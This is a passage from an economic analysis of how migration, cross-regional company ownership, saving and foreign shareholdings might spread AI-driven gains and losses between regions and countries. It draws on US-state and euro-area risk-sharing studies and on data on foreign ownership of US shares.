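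*Risk Sharing in Currency Unions* (Kohler, Müller and Wellmann, 2021), published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), provides a separate check. It uses annual data for US states from 1963 to 2017 and quarterly data for the 19 euro-area countries from 1998 to 2018, and counts both private and public consumption for both groups. It starts from total output instead of output per resident, so it can include people moving away as the first step in absorbing a shock.

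| Share of a shock (%) | US states | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | 8 | 2 |
| Capital channel | 46 | 9 |
| Transfers | 6 | 3 |
| Saving | 21 | 21 |
| Uncushioned | 20 | 66 |

The uncushioned shares are close to Gervais and Hosseini's 15% and 61% for the 2010s, despite the different periods and definitions. But the two studies disagree about how risk sharing has changed. Gervais and Hosseini find that Europe's improvement after the crisis came entirely from saving, which went from amplifying shocks to absorbing 37% of them. Kohler and colleagues find that saving absorbed less after 2007 than before and that overall risk sharing in the euro area got worse. This may be partly because Kohler and colleagues' later period includes the 2008–2009 crash, which Gervais and Hosseini leave out. For American states, Kohler and colleagues put the uncushioned share at 28% in the 1990s and 9% in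 2001–2007, while Gervais and Hosseini put it at 43% for 1996–2007.

The uncushioned share also depends on the size of the regions. When Kohler and colleagues combine the 50 states and the District of Columbia into nine large regions, it rises from 20% to 36%, and with four regions it is 48%. Among nine euro countries it is 59%. So part of the contrast between American states and European countries may come from comparing small places with large ones. Kohler and colleagues suggest that people often migrate between states of the same region, and neighbouring states may also share companies and jobs. This is discouraging for sharing AI's gains and losses, because the sharing would have to be between nations, some of them very large.

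European financial integration has been uneven since these estimates. The European Central Bank's *Financial integration and structure in the euro area* (2026) finds that debt markets and lending between banks have become more integrated since late 2022. Equity markets have become less integrated, and direct investment between euro countries has dropped to historic lows. Only around 8% of bank loans to companies, households and governments go to borrowers in other euro countries. Consumption in euro countries appears to be better protected against shocks than before, according to the Banque de France's *Euro area financial integration improves despite persistent fragmentation, ECB report shows*. If so, the improvement more likely came through lending than through ownership, and lending mainly helps with temporary losses.

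### Ireland and other distortions

When a multinational moves profits or patents to Ireland on paper, Irish output jumps but household spending doesn't change. In a regression, this looks like an enormous shock that Ireland absorbed almost perfectly, and it gets great weight because the formula squares the size of each shock. Excluding Ireland raises Gervais and Hosseini's estimate of the uncushioned share for the EU in 2010–2019 from 61% to 79%. Kohler and colleagues drop Ireland's figures for 2015, when an accounting change produced an extraordinary increase in output.

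Leaving Ireland out lowers the capital channel's share only from 3% to −1%. Because the shares must add up to 100%, most of the other 14 points of the change must come from a smaller share for saving. A likely reason is that Irish national income includes items that Ireland's statistics office leaves out of its modified figure. Residents never had that money to spend, but it counts as saving. If transfers stay near zero, saving in the rest of the EU absorbed a little over 20% of a shock, which is close to Kohler and colleagues' figure and well short of the American 36%. The post-crisis convergence in saving between Europe and the United States may therefore partly reflect how Irish income is measured.

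AI could produce more cases like Ireland, because companies can easily transfer models and software between subsidiaries. A country that holds these assets only on paper would appear to share much of its gains with other countries, even though its residents had gained nothing.

Estimates for a single year are too noisy to be very useful, since each rests on 51 American observations or 27 European ones. Averages over several years still depend on the data source. Gervais and Hosseini also estimate Europe's uncushioned share year by year from the Penn World Table. The ten-year moving average of these estimates stays around 50–65% from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s and falls below 20% by the late 2010s. Their main estimates, from World Bank data, are 115% and 61% for roughly the same periods. They trust regressions that pool many years more than yearly ones, but a difference this large still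 weakens the claim that European consumption used to overreact. In every version, American states share much more than European countries do.

### From ordinary shocks to AI

All these shares are averages over ordinary good and bad years. A loss from AI may last much longer, and sharing works less well for longer losses. Kohler and colleagues repeated their estimates with growth measured over longer intervals.

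| Growth measured over | US capital channel | US saving | US uncushioned | Euro area uncushioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 21% | 20% | 66% |
| 3 years | 36% | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| 5 years | 34% | 4% | 39% | 69% |

Over five years, saving cushions almost none of a shock in the United States, and the uncushioned share doubles. Gervais and Hosseini find that the capital channel also weakens, from 49% over one year to 27% over five. The euro area hardly changes, because less of a shock was shared there to begin with. Sørensen and Yosha found a similar pattern in earlier data. Over three-year intervals, 34% of a shock went uncushioned in US states and 75% in rich countries.

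As a rough guide, if AI left a region's output 10% behind the others, the five-year shares imply that consumption would fall behind by 3.9% in a US state and 6.9% in a euro country. The one-year shares imply 2.0% and 6.6%. Even five years is a short period for a town that has permanently lost its main industry.

Another problem is that the regression is linear, which implies that regions absorb the same fraction of a gain as of a loss, and of a 40% shock as of a 4% shock. Buffers have limits that small shocks seldom reach. If company profits make up 20 of a region's output of 100, they can absorb a fall of 10 but not one of 40, and a government that can borrow through one bad year may not be able to borrow through ten. The data behind the estimates include few shocks that large, and those few may be as unusual as Ireland's.

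AI could also raise or lower growth in the same countries year after year. Kohler and colleagues subtract each region's average growth before estimating, so if AI had added one percentage point to a country's growth in every year of their sample, none of that gain would have counted as a shock. Gervais and Hosseini make no such adjustment, so consistently faster growth does count in their figures, but they estimate a single slope for it and ordinary fluctuations together.

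The method may even miss the losses that worry people most, because it measures shocks by changes in output. Suppose a region produces 100, of which 60 goes to local workers and 40 to shareholders elsewhere. Companies then replace a third of the workers with AI that they run themselves at almost no cost. Output is still 100, but wages fall to 40 and profits rise to 60. Residents have lost a third of their income, yet the region's output gap is zero, so it has no weight in the regression. The capital channel looks protective in American data because profits usually fall along with output, so outside shareholders bear some of the loss. In this example, outside ownership instead sends the lost wages to shareholders elsewhere.

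The method also misses the effect of cheaper imports, but for a different reason. Sørensen and Yosha adjust output and income for the country's consumer prices, so a fall in the price of imported AI services raises measured output before the first step. The output figure they start from therefore already includes the insurance through prices that Cole and Obstfeld described, and none of the four shares includes it.

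The evidence also comes from a narrow set of places. Gervais and Hosseini cover US states and the EU, and Kohler and colleagues cover US states and the euro area. Sørensen and Yosha's widest group is the 1996 OECD members except Luxembourg and Mexico. None of these samples includes a low-income country, where people have fewer savings and foreign shares to fall back on.

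## Companies owned across regions

The capital channel absorbs a large part of any shock to an American state. When a state's output falls, its companies' profits fall much more than its workers' pay, and the owners of those companies live all over the country. Gervais and Hosseini call this the corporate buffer and attribute 85–93% of the capital channel to it, depending on the period. They find that dividends from shares that households own in other states explain little of the channel, though economists long assumed that it worked through them.

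### Inside the capital channel

Gervais and Hosseini divide the gap between a state's output and its residents' income into three parts. The gap between output and earnings covers everything that goes to profits, depreciation or taxes on production instead of to employees and the self-employed. Commuting across state lines and social insurance contributions account for the difference between what people earn in the state and what its residents earn. Dividends, interest and rent make up the rest of residents' income. The usual regression, applied to each part, gives the share of an output shock that it absorbs. (The figures do not always add up because of rounding.)

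| Share of a shock absorbed (%) | 1998–2022 | 1998–2007 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate buffer | 45 | 48 | 39 |
| Commuting and social insurance | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dividends, interest and rent | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole capital channel | 49 | 56 | 42 |

If a state's output falls by 1% relative to the country's, its earnings fall by only about 0.55%. Taxes on production explain almost none of this difference, because they make up less than 6% of the gap between output and employees' pay. Gross profits make up the rest.

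The 4% for dividends, interest and rent has a standard error of 8 points, so the true figure could be below zero or as high as 20%. It also combines dividends from distant companies with rent on local property, which tends to rise and fall with the local economy. The household contribution is probably small, but the data do not rule out an effect from shares held elsewhere.

Companies with branches in many regions can also spread a loss through their own budgets. *Firms' Internal Networks and Local Economic Shocks* (Giroud and Mueller, 2017) studied American shops, restaurants and similar businesses during the Great Recession, when falling house prices cut local spending. When house prices fell by 10% in the other regions where a company operated, it cut jobs at a given branch by 0.28%. The study compared branches of different companies in the same ZIP code and industry, so a local slump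 cannot explain the cuts. Branches of multi-region companies also reacted less to slumps in their own region. Some of the loss therefore fell on workers elsewhere as well as on shareholders. Giroud and Mueller found this only in companies that were short of money, with no sign of it in the least constrained ones.

### Shocks from outside the state

A fall in profits can also lower output, because profits are part of output. If a price war cuts the profits of a state's shops, the state's output falls too while pay stays the same, and the regression shows a buffer even though there was no insurance. An error in the profit figures would have the same effect.

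Gervais and Hosseini predict each state's growth from its mix of industries. They multiply each of 16 industries' share of the state's 1997 output by that industry's growth in the rest of the country, then add up the results. For example, if mining grows by 10% elsewhere and every other industry grows by 2%, the predicted growth is 3.6% for a state with 20% of its output in mining and 2.4% for a state with 5%. The regression uses only these predicted differences, which local price wars and local data errors should not affect.

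This method gives a larger corporate buffer, 63% of a shock instead of 45%. Gervais and Hosseini conclude that their ordinary estimate is, if anything, too low. But the whole capital channel shrinks from 49% to 37%, because dividends, interest and rent now make shocks worse by 25%. They suggest that a boom pushes up local rents and property values, which adds to residents' income when their state is already doing well. The 25% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 20 points. For 1998–2007, the same method cuts the whole channel from 56% to 21%. The results therefore support the claim that profits take the shock first, but residents seem less protected than the ordinary estimates imply.

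Gervais and Hosseini describe the predicted changes as supply shocks, but an industry can also grow nationally because demand for its product rises, as mining does when oil becomes expensive. Industries with large national swings may also have unusually high profits as a share of output, which would raise the 63%.

### What remains after five years

The buffer weakens when growth is measured over longer intervals.

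| Growth measured over | Capital channel | Corporate buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 45% |
| 2 years | 37% | 39% |
| 3 years | 28% | 31% |
| 4 years | 27% | 29% |
| 5 years | 27% | 28% |

Gervais and Hosseini attribute the pattern to two ways of setting pay. Some employers agree wages in advance, so profits fall first and workers are protected only until wages adjust, within three or four years. Others, such as national chains, set pay by national conditions, so a local slump does not reduce it even in the long run, and shareholders bear the loss. Gervais and Hosseini treat the 27% that remains after five years, which is 55% of the one-year figure, as lasting insurance.

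Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2005), in *Insurance within the Firm*, used Italian company records to match workers with their employers and similarly found that companies fully absorbed temporary shocks but insured workers only partly against permanent ones. They measured shocks as unexplained changes in a company's value added, according to Pistaferri's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Firm-Level Risks, Lifetime Earnings Uncertainty, and Household Savings*.

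For a household facing a permanent loss, the later years matter most. Gervais and Hosseini weight the protection in each future year by how much a household values income in that year. They find that capital-market insurance is worth about 28% of a permanent shock. Protection in the early years is worth more to people who cannot borrow while they look for other work.

### The diversified share

The φ in the earlier two-region example is the diversified share, the part of a local output change that does not reach residents' income. Gervais and Hosseini's full formula for it also includes pay earned elsewhere:

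diversified share = (share of capital income owned elsewhere × capital's share of a change in output) + (share of labour income earned elsewhere × labour's share of the change)

In symbols, φ = μ × α̃ + λ × (1 − α̃).

Capital's share of a *change* in output is much larger than its share of output itself. In the average American state, capital receives 38% of output and labour 62%. But earnings move by only 0.55% for each 1% of output, so labour gets 0.62 × 0.55 = 34 cents of an extra dollar and capital gets 66. Commuters and remote workers contribute almost nothing in the data, so the second half of the formula is about zero. For the United States the formula then gives

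0.74 × 0.66 = 0.49

which is the size of the capital channel. However, Gervais and Hosseini did not observe the 0.74. They calculated it as the share of capital income that outsiders would have to own for the formula to match the 49%. They consider it plausible because Americans hold listed companies through mutual funds and pension plans, while the other quarter would belong to owners of small businesses and local property. The American calculation is therefore an interpretation of the capital channel and cannot confirm it.

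When an EU country's output rises by 1% relative to the rest of the EU, its profits rise by about 1.26%, compared with 1.55% in an American state. If profits make up 38% of output in Europe as well, about 48 cents of each extra euro of output goes to profits. With American ownership patterns, the European capital channel would absorb about 35% of a shock (0.74 × 0.48). In practice it absorbs almost nothing. French companies, for example, belong mostly to French shareholders, so France's losses stay in France and μ in the formula is close to zero.

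Gervais and Hosseini report that their model accounts for 77% of the difference in uncushioned shares between the United States and the EU. This figure is the measured American channel (49 points) divided by the measured difference (64 points), assuming the European channel is zero. It indicates the size of the capital channel, but other differences between the two economies could explain it.

One such difference is that the American channel also counts retained profits, so a cut in them looks like risk sharing in Texas but not in France, even if every shareholder is local. Alcidi, D'Imperio and Thirion (2017), in *Risk-sharing and Consumption-smoothing Patterns in the US and the Euro Area*, applied the American method to 11 euro countries. Over 1998–2013, the capital channel absorbed 10% of a shock in the euro area and 47% in the United States. Within that period, the euro area's figure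 was 29% in 1998–2007, 33% in 2008–09 and −7% in 2010–13.

In Germany, France and four other core euro countries, the recalculated capital channel absorbed 61% of a shock in 2008–09, compared with 34% in the United States. Alcidi and colleagues attribute this mainly to company saving. The capital channel can therefore be large even with few foreign shareholders, and some of the American buffer may also come from locally owned companies that cut their saving.

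That part should fade, because companies cannot keep paying dividends out of shrinking profits forever. Alcidi and colleagues find that the American channel falls from 48% over one year to 32% over five, and that the European one disappears after four. The five-year American figure is better evidence of cross-state ownership than the one-year figure. Applying Gervais and Hosseini's formula to their five-year estimates gives capital about 55 cents of each extra dollar and outsiders about 49% of capital income, compared with 74% in the one-year calculation. Ownership does not change that much with the length of the period measured, so the one-year calculation probably overstates outside ownership. Shocks also last longer in the euro area, averaging nearly five years in some countries against about two in most American states, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

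### An AI example

The formula has a single ownership share for all capital, but a country can own all its offices and none of the AI that works in them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore use two. Leaving out taxes and transfers, their formula is

residents' income = wages + (1 − foreign-owned share of capital) × capital income + (1 − foreign-owned share of AI) × AI income

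The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers come from no study. A region produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. Outsiders own three-quarters of its companies, so residents keep 10 of the profit. Residents also receive 30 from shares in ordinary companies elsewhere, which brings their income to 100. A foreign company sells AI services, and residents own none of it. The table shows three things that could happen:

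- **Customers leave.** People who used the region's bookkeeping companies switch to the foreign AI service. Output falls by 12, of which profits bear 8 and wages 4.
- **Companies replace staff.** The bookkeeping companies keep their customers but replace workers who earned 20 with the AI service, which costs 12. Sales do not change, but the imported service reduces the region's output by 12. Wages fall by 20 and profits rise by 8.
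- **A data centre opens.** A foreign company builds it, adding 12 to output. Local workers earn 2 of that and the foreign owner takes 10.

| | Output | Wages | Residents' share of local profits | Income from shares elsewhere | Residents' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Customers leave | 88 | 56 | 8 | 30 | 94 |
| Companies replace staff | 88 | 40 | 12 | 30 | 82 |
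| A data centre opens | 112 | 62 | 10 | 30 | 102 |

When customers leave, outside owners absorb half of the loss, much as they do in an ordinary American slump. If companies instead replace staff, output falls by the same 12, but residents lose 18 because outside owners gain 6 from the savings on wages. Capital's share of the change in output is negative, since profits rise by 8 while output falls by 12. The diversified share is 0.75 × (−8/12) = −0.5, so residents lose 1.5 times the fall in output.

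The example assumes that the dismissed workers find no other job and that bookkeeping prices stay the same. New jobs would reduce the loss. If competition forced the companies to cut their prices, the 8 they saved would go to their customers instead of their owners, and some of those customers may live in the region.

The data centre raises output by 12 but residents' income by only 2. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar split for the EU. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% and wages by 2.8%. If foreign investors own all the added capital, residents gain only the wage increase. Wages start at about half of output in the model, so this gain is worth about 1.5% of output. Outside owners also share in the profits of successful local companies. For example, investors hold 20.49% of TSMC's shares through American depositary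 receipts, which are certificates that trade in the United States.

Shares in ordinary companies elsewhere help if those companies save money too. If a hundred identical regions replace staff at the same time, residents' shares elsewhere pay 36 instead of 30, and their income is 88. They still lose 12, the fee the AI seller collects from each region. However widely residents own the companies that buy AI, they can recover part of that fee only through a claim on the seller. If running the service costs the seller 3 of every 12, a region that owned a hundredth of the seller would receive 9, and its income would be 97.

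### Integrating companies or owning AI sellers

Gervais and Hosseini conclude that Europe would share more risk by integrating its companies across borders than by persuading more households to buy shares. Their results partly support this, since outside ownership of a region's companies protects the region even if its residents hold no shares. This matters for poor countries whose people have few savings. If a foreign AI service took customers from a call-centre company in such a country, foreign shareholders would bear some of the loss, but only while the company stayed open.

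The contrast between companies and households is not sharp, because most outside owners are households that invest through mutual funds and pension plans. A company that operates in every EU country but belongs only to Germans passes its Greek losses to Germany, but its German losses stay in Germany. Cross-border mergers would therefore share risk widely only if the merged companies' shareholders also lived in many countries.

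When companies replace staff with AI, ownership across regions makes a region's loss worse. If residents of the region in the example had owned all their local companies and nothing elsewhere, they would have lost 12 instead of 18 when their employers replaced staff, because all the savings would have stayed with them. But they would have lost 12 instead of 6 when customers left. A country that exports call-centre services may be more exposed to losing customers, and one with many office workers to losing jobs, so the same advice about ownership would not suit both. Outside ownership may also rise as automation spreads, as it does in Wossnig's simulation.

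For this kind of loss, who owns the AI sellers matters more than how far ordinary companies have integrated. Households can buy shares in some of these sellers on the stock market, but Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that they cannot buy enough. In Chen's model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. Listed AI shares pay more when this happens, but founders and early investors hold much of the gain in stakes that the public cannot buy, and some of the companies that will profit may not exist yet. This insurance is also expensive, since investors pay roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI shares as for other shares if such an advance has a 1% chance of arriving each period. AI agents wrote the paper apart from its preface, in which Chen warns that one of its results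 on slowing AI development is incorrect as written. The argument about unlisted stakes does not depend on that result.

Shares in AI sellers would also have to belong to the people who lose wages. The calculations above treat a region's residents as a single household, but share ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for listed shares in the United States, and they expect income from AI to be more concentrated than income from other capital. If the region's 9 from its stake in the AI seller went to a few wealthy families, the average income would be 97, but the dismissed bookkeepers would still have lost their wages.

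## Foreign holdings of AI company shares

Foreigners already have a sizeable stake in the American stock boom. At the end of 2025 they held $22.3 trillion of US shares, according to *Honey, Who Shrunk the U.S. Income Surplus?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog. They also held $20.3 trillion of direct investment (American subsidiaries of foreign companies and large stakes in American companies). Government statisticians have since cut the direct investment figure to $14.5 trillion, for reasons relevant to who owns AI.

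Foreigners owned 18.3% of all US shares in June 2025, up from 11% in 2008, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities as of June 30, 2025* (2026). Their holdings grew by $3.0 trillion over the previous year, with $2.2 trillion coming from price rises and $0.6 trillion from new purchases. The total value of US shares rose by about $12.5 trillion over the same year, so foreign owners received roughly 18 cents of each dollar of that increase.

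These figures cover all kinds of American companies. Rishabh and Shreeti found that American AI companies were worth about as much as a year of US output in 2025, or some $30 trillion. If foreigners own 18% of these companies, as they do of the rest, their stake is worth roughly $5.5 trillion. The true figure may be lower, because founders and early investors keep large stakes in some AI companies.

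### How rising share prices move wealth abroad

Suppose an AI company in country A is worth 100. A's residents own 80 of it and residents of country B own 20. If the company's value triples to 300, A's residents hold 240 and B's hold 60. B's claims on A have grown by 40 without anyone buying or selling shares, so A's net international investment position (NIIP) falls by 40 and B's rises by 40. Economists call this a valuation effect.

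A looks like a deeper debtor after the boom, even though its residents have gained 160. If the price then falls by a quarter, to 225, A's residents lose 60 and B's lose 15, but A's NIIP improves by 15. A country's NIIP can therefore worsen because its companies have become more valuable.

National income excludes increases in share prices, so the studies of the capital channel miss this way of sharing a boom. If B's residents sold some of their shares and spent the money, the regressions would count the extra spending under the saving channel rather than the capital channel.

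So far, foreign shareholders have gained from the AI boom almost entirely through higher share prices. American investors hold $15.1 trillion of foreign shares and foreigners hold $22.3 trillion of American shares, but Americans have received roughly $70–120 billion more in dividends each year since 2019. The wider American income balance, which includes interest and the profits of subsidiaries, went from a surplus of $247 billion in 2019 to a deficit of $48 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026). Liberty Street Economics attributes the shrinking surplus to higher interest payments on American debt, which have little to do with AI.

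### Why American net debt shrank on paper

The New York Fed post puts the American net international investment position at −$27.5 trillion at the end of 2025, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *International Investment Position* (2026) puts it at −$22.42 trillion in the middle of 2026. The bureau changed its method between those dates, so the $5 trillion difference does not show that the country cut its net debt by that much in six months.

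| Date | Before the June 2026 revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | −$27.54 trillion | −$21.87 trillion |
| End of March 2026 | | −$21.27 trillion |
| End of June 2026 | | −$22.42 trillion |

The bureau introduced the new basis in *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). On that basis, the position worsened by about half a trillion dollars in the first half of 2026.

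The change concerns direct investment. Unlike a share in Microsoft, an American subsidiary of a foreign company usually has no market price, because its parent owns it outright. The bureau therefore takes the subsidiary's book value and scales it up in line with share prices. Until 2026 it used the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It now uses price indexes for the industries in which foreigners have invested. If a Japanese carmaker's American plants had a book value of 100, the S&P 500 doubled, and car companies' shares rose by 20%, the old method would value the plants at 200 and the new one at 120.

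Brookings' *A sizable, sensible downward revision to official measures of foreign direct investment* explains that most of this investment is in industries such as chemicals, finance, retail and cars, while technology companies drove the rise in the index. Because other countries had not recorded the inflated gains in their own assets, the world's recorded direct investment liabilities had grown well above its recorded assets. The revision almost closed that gap, which is good evidence that the earlier figure was wrong.

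Foreign direct investors mostly own factories, banks and shops in the United States, and their gains from AI are modest. Foreigners hold most of their stake in the American AI boom through ordinary shares. The revision also lowers foreign claims by $5.7 trillion, which removes roughly half of the net $10 trillion that the New York Fed post estimated the United States had lost from valuation changes since 2019.

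Even the new figure may overstate American debt. The bureau still uses foreign share prices to value American companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the recorded value of Apple's foreign operations rises only as fast as foreign stock markets do.

### From privilege to giveaway

For decades the United States imported more than it exported without sinking deeply into debt, because its investments abroad earned more and gained more value than foreigners' investments in America. Economists call this advantage the "exorbitant privilege". Avdjiev, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Cobweb of Global Imbalances*, examine how it ended. They use data for 28 economies, which produce about 85% of world output, from 1980 to 2024, and split each country's change in position into parts:

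change in NIIP = trade balance + investment income + other income + valuation effects + other adjustments

They find that valuation effects turned against the United States after about 2010, and they call the new situation a "generous giveaway". Between 2010 and 2024 the American position worsened by 82% of a year's output. Valuation losses came to 52% of output, nearly two-thirds of the total. American shares rose faster than foreign ones, so foreigners' holdings gained value faster than Americans' holdings abroad. The dollar also rose, which reduced the dollar value of American assets in other currencies.

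About three-quarters of the economies in the sample gained over the same years. Valuation gains were worth 143% of a year's output in Norway, 84% in Canada, 73% in South Africa and 43% in the United Kingdom. Japan, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia lost between 34% and 41%.

Britain gained because British shares did poorly and the pound fell, which reduced the value of what foreigners owned in Britain relative to what Britons owned abroad. Avdjiev and colleagues describe this as natural risk sharing, because wealth moves from the country that does well to the one that does badly without a government transfer. It's the closest thing in these data to the insurance in Sørensen and Yosha's model, though it protects only countries that already hold foreign assets.

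The size of the giveaway is less certain than its direction, because the paper appeared a month before the American revision and uses the older, larger estimates of direct investment. Avdjiev and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an estimate of −67% of output, instead of −90%, for the American position in 2024. Foreign owners also paid market prices for their shares, and Americans still hold more than four-fifths of the US market.

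### If American share prices fall

Foreign owners also lose when American shares fall. Avdjiev and colleagues calculate what would happen if American shares fell by about 25%, which would undo their lead over other markets since 2019. They multiply each country's holdings by the price change and hold everything else constant, including exchange rates and interest rates. American net debt shrinks by more than $7 trillion, while almost every other country's position gets worse.

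They apply the 25% fall to direct investment too. If AI shares caused the slump, a Dutch company's American factory might lose little value. The last column of the table therefore counts only shares. It shows a quarter of each country's US shareholdings in June 2025, as listed by the U.S. Treasury, divided by the country's 2024 output.

| Country | Loss in Avdjiev and colleagues' scenario (% of output) | Loss on US shares alone (% of output) |
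|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 63 | 9 |
| Norway | about 46 | 43 |
| Canada | 43 | 23 |
| Switzerland | 43 | 25 |
| Sweden | 35 | 16 |
| Belgium | 23 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 14 |

The two columns nearly agree for Norway, which holds its American wealth mainly in shares. They differ most for the Netherlands and Belgium, which Avdjiev and colleagues count among the financial centres, where companies hold investments on behalf of owners elsewhere. The last column is probably too low for some countries, because American shares that a Dutch pension fund buys through an Irish investment fund appear in the data as Irish holdings. Still, the last column would probably be the better guide if the slump were mostly about AI.

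Americans would bear most of the loss from a fall in US shares. A 25% fall from their June 2025 value of $108.6 trillion would erase about $27 trillion, of which Americans would lose $22 trillion and foreigners $5 trillion. A falling dollar could add to the foreigners' losses. If American shares fell by 25% and the dollar fell by 20% against the krone, an investor in Oslo would be left with 60% of the shares' original value in kroner (0.75 × 0.8).

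In a harsher scenario, every stock market loses its gains since 2019, and American shares fall by 45%. Norway's net equity holdings then drop from about 290% of output to about 190%. Switzerland's drop from 20% of output to nearly -70%, which means foreigners own more equity there than the Swiss own abroad.

Avdjiev and colleagues cite research that Americans spend about 2.8 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, Canada's loss of 23% of output would reduce spending by about 0.6% of output. They expect a weaker effect for foreign shares, since companies and investment funds hold many of them and would absorb part of the loss. They also cite a 2025 paper by Meyer, which finds that the long rise in American shares did little for the welfare of most other countries because the owners did not sell. Owners who never sold also lose less when the gain disappears. The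 greater danger is that funds with large losses may have to sell other assets quickly, which would spread the slump to people who own no AI shares.

### Who owns the shares

Residents of advanced economies held $15.5 trillion of the $19.9 trillion in shares that foreigners owned in June 2025, while residents of emerging economies held only $1.8 trillion. Caribbean financial centres held most of the rest. The table shows some of these holdings per person.

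| Holders | US shares, June 2025 ($ billion) | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 826 | $147,000 |
| Canada | 2,065 | $50,000 |
| Sweden | 396 | $37,000 |
| Japan | 1,169 | $9,500 |
| Germany | 572 | $6,800 |
| Mainland China | 344 | $240 |
| Africa | 38 | $25 |

Norway's figure is so high mainly because its government invests oil money abroad through a state fund. The same is true of some Gulf countries. China, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates together hold about $1.2 trillion, which would be two-thirds of the emerging-market total. The remaining $600 billion or so belongs to countries that together have more than five billion people, which is little more than $100 per person.

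Residents of the poorest countries hold almost no US shares. Preliminary data in the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities as of June 30, 2024* (2025) imply that residents of Afghanistan held about $2 million of them, or about five cents per person. Algeria's residents held at most $8 million.

The gap has not narrowed during the boom. Emerging economies held 10.6% of foreign-owned US shares in 2008 and 8.9% in 2025. They hold more in US government bonds ($2.3 trillion) than in US shares, largely because their central banks keep reserves in safe assets. These bonds pay the same interest however profitable AI becomes, so they provide almost no claim on AI profits, but they also protect their holders from a crash.

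The data record where the holder is, which may not be where the owner lives. Funds and other holders in the Cayman Islands, Luxembourg and Ireland have $5.0 trillion of US shares, a quarter of the foreign total. Americans own some of these shares, so foreigners actually own less than 18.3% of the market. Rich people in poor countries may own others, which the table would not count under those countries.

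Ownership is uneven inside the rich countries too. Governments and central banks hold 11% of foreign-owned US shares. Most of the rest belongs to people through pension funds, insurers and investment funds, or to wealthy households directly. Large pension funds in Canada and the Netherlands invest abroad for many ordinary workers, who therefore own American AI shares without choosing them. People without steady jobs usually have small pensions, so they gain little from these shares.

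Avdjiev and colleagues cite research from Sweden that finds the poorer half of the population spends about 13% of a gain in wealth, while everyone else spends about 5%. Gains that go to large shareholders therefore raise consumption less than the same gains would if they went to people with smaller portfolios.

### Listed and unlisted companies

A foreign saver can buy shares in Nvidia or Microsoft through a cheap index fund. Shares in AI model developers have been harder to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars before ordinary savers could buy their shares on an exchange. Until then, the gains went to founders, employees, investment funds and the large companies that backed them.

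Foreign shareholders do own some of these companies indirectly. The listed American giants take part in most investment deals involving model developers, so anyone who owns shares in the giants also owns a little of the developers. This indirect claim is considerably diluted. If a stake in a developer makes up a twentieth of a giant's value, a tenfold rise in the developer's value raises the giant's by only 45%.

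Official statistics help little in measuring foreign ownership of unlisted AI companies. The Treasury counts unlisted equity together with ordinary shares, and it warns that estimates of the total amount of unlisted equity are rough. If AI profits go mainly to listed chipmakers and cloud companies, foreign savers who own shares in those companies will receive some of the gains. Chen's argument that the public cannot buy enough protection is stronger if the profits go to companies that stay private.

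### Home bias and the hedge against lost wages

Investors everywhere hold far more domestic shares than a diversified portfolio would contain, a pattern known as home bias. Americans, for example, held $15.2 trillion of foreign shares at the end of 2025 (U.S. Treasury, 2026), roughly 15% of all the shares they owned. American companies make up about 75% of the MSCI World, an index of shares in rich countries, so a portfolio that followed it would be about 25% foreign.

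Home bias leads investors in other countries to own too few shares in the United States, where most of the listed AI companies are. A German who held the same index would have three-quarters of the investment in American shares. Some of the bias has practical causes, such as unfamiliarity with foreign companies, taxes and the risk that a foreign government will restrict what outsiders may own.

Marianne Baxter and Urban Jermann argued in a 1997 paper, *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Worse Than You Think*, that home bias in share ownership is even less sensible than it looks. Most people's largest asset is their future wages, which already depend on the home economy. Baxter and Jermann found that the returns to labour and capital moved closely together within each of four rich countries, so owning domestic shares adds to a risk people already carry through their wages.

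The best holding of domestic shares, as a fraction of total wealth including future wages, is in the simplest case

domestic shares = home country's share of the world economy − wages' share of wealth

Suppose a country makes up 10% of the world economy, and a worker's wealth of 100 consists of 60 in future wages and 40 in savings. The worker wants only 10 tied to the home economy, but future wages already account for 60. The formula therefore gives −50 for domestic shares, so the worker should sell 50 of them short (borrowing shares and selling them, to gain if their price falls) and put 90 into foreign shares, though almost nobody holds a portfolio like this.

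The result depends on wages and profits rising and falling together. Laura Bottazzi, Paolo Pesenti and Eric van Wincoop had already pointed out in 1996 that some shocks shift income from workers to owners of capital. Domestic shares then pay out when wages fall, so it makes sense to hold them. They found that this could explain part of the home bias in rich countries.

AI could produce both patterns. As in the earlier bookkeeping example, owning domestic shares adds to a worker's loss when customers leave for a foreign AI service, but offsets part of it when companies replace their staff with AI. A worker who does not know which will happen is better off owning shares in the companies that sell AI, because those companies' profits rise in both cases.

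Many of the companies that sell AI are American, so home bias happens to give American shareholders some protection against losses from AI. For German or Kenyan workers, home bias instead keeps savings out of the companies that would profit from the loss of their jobs.

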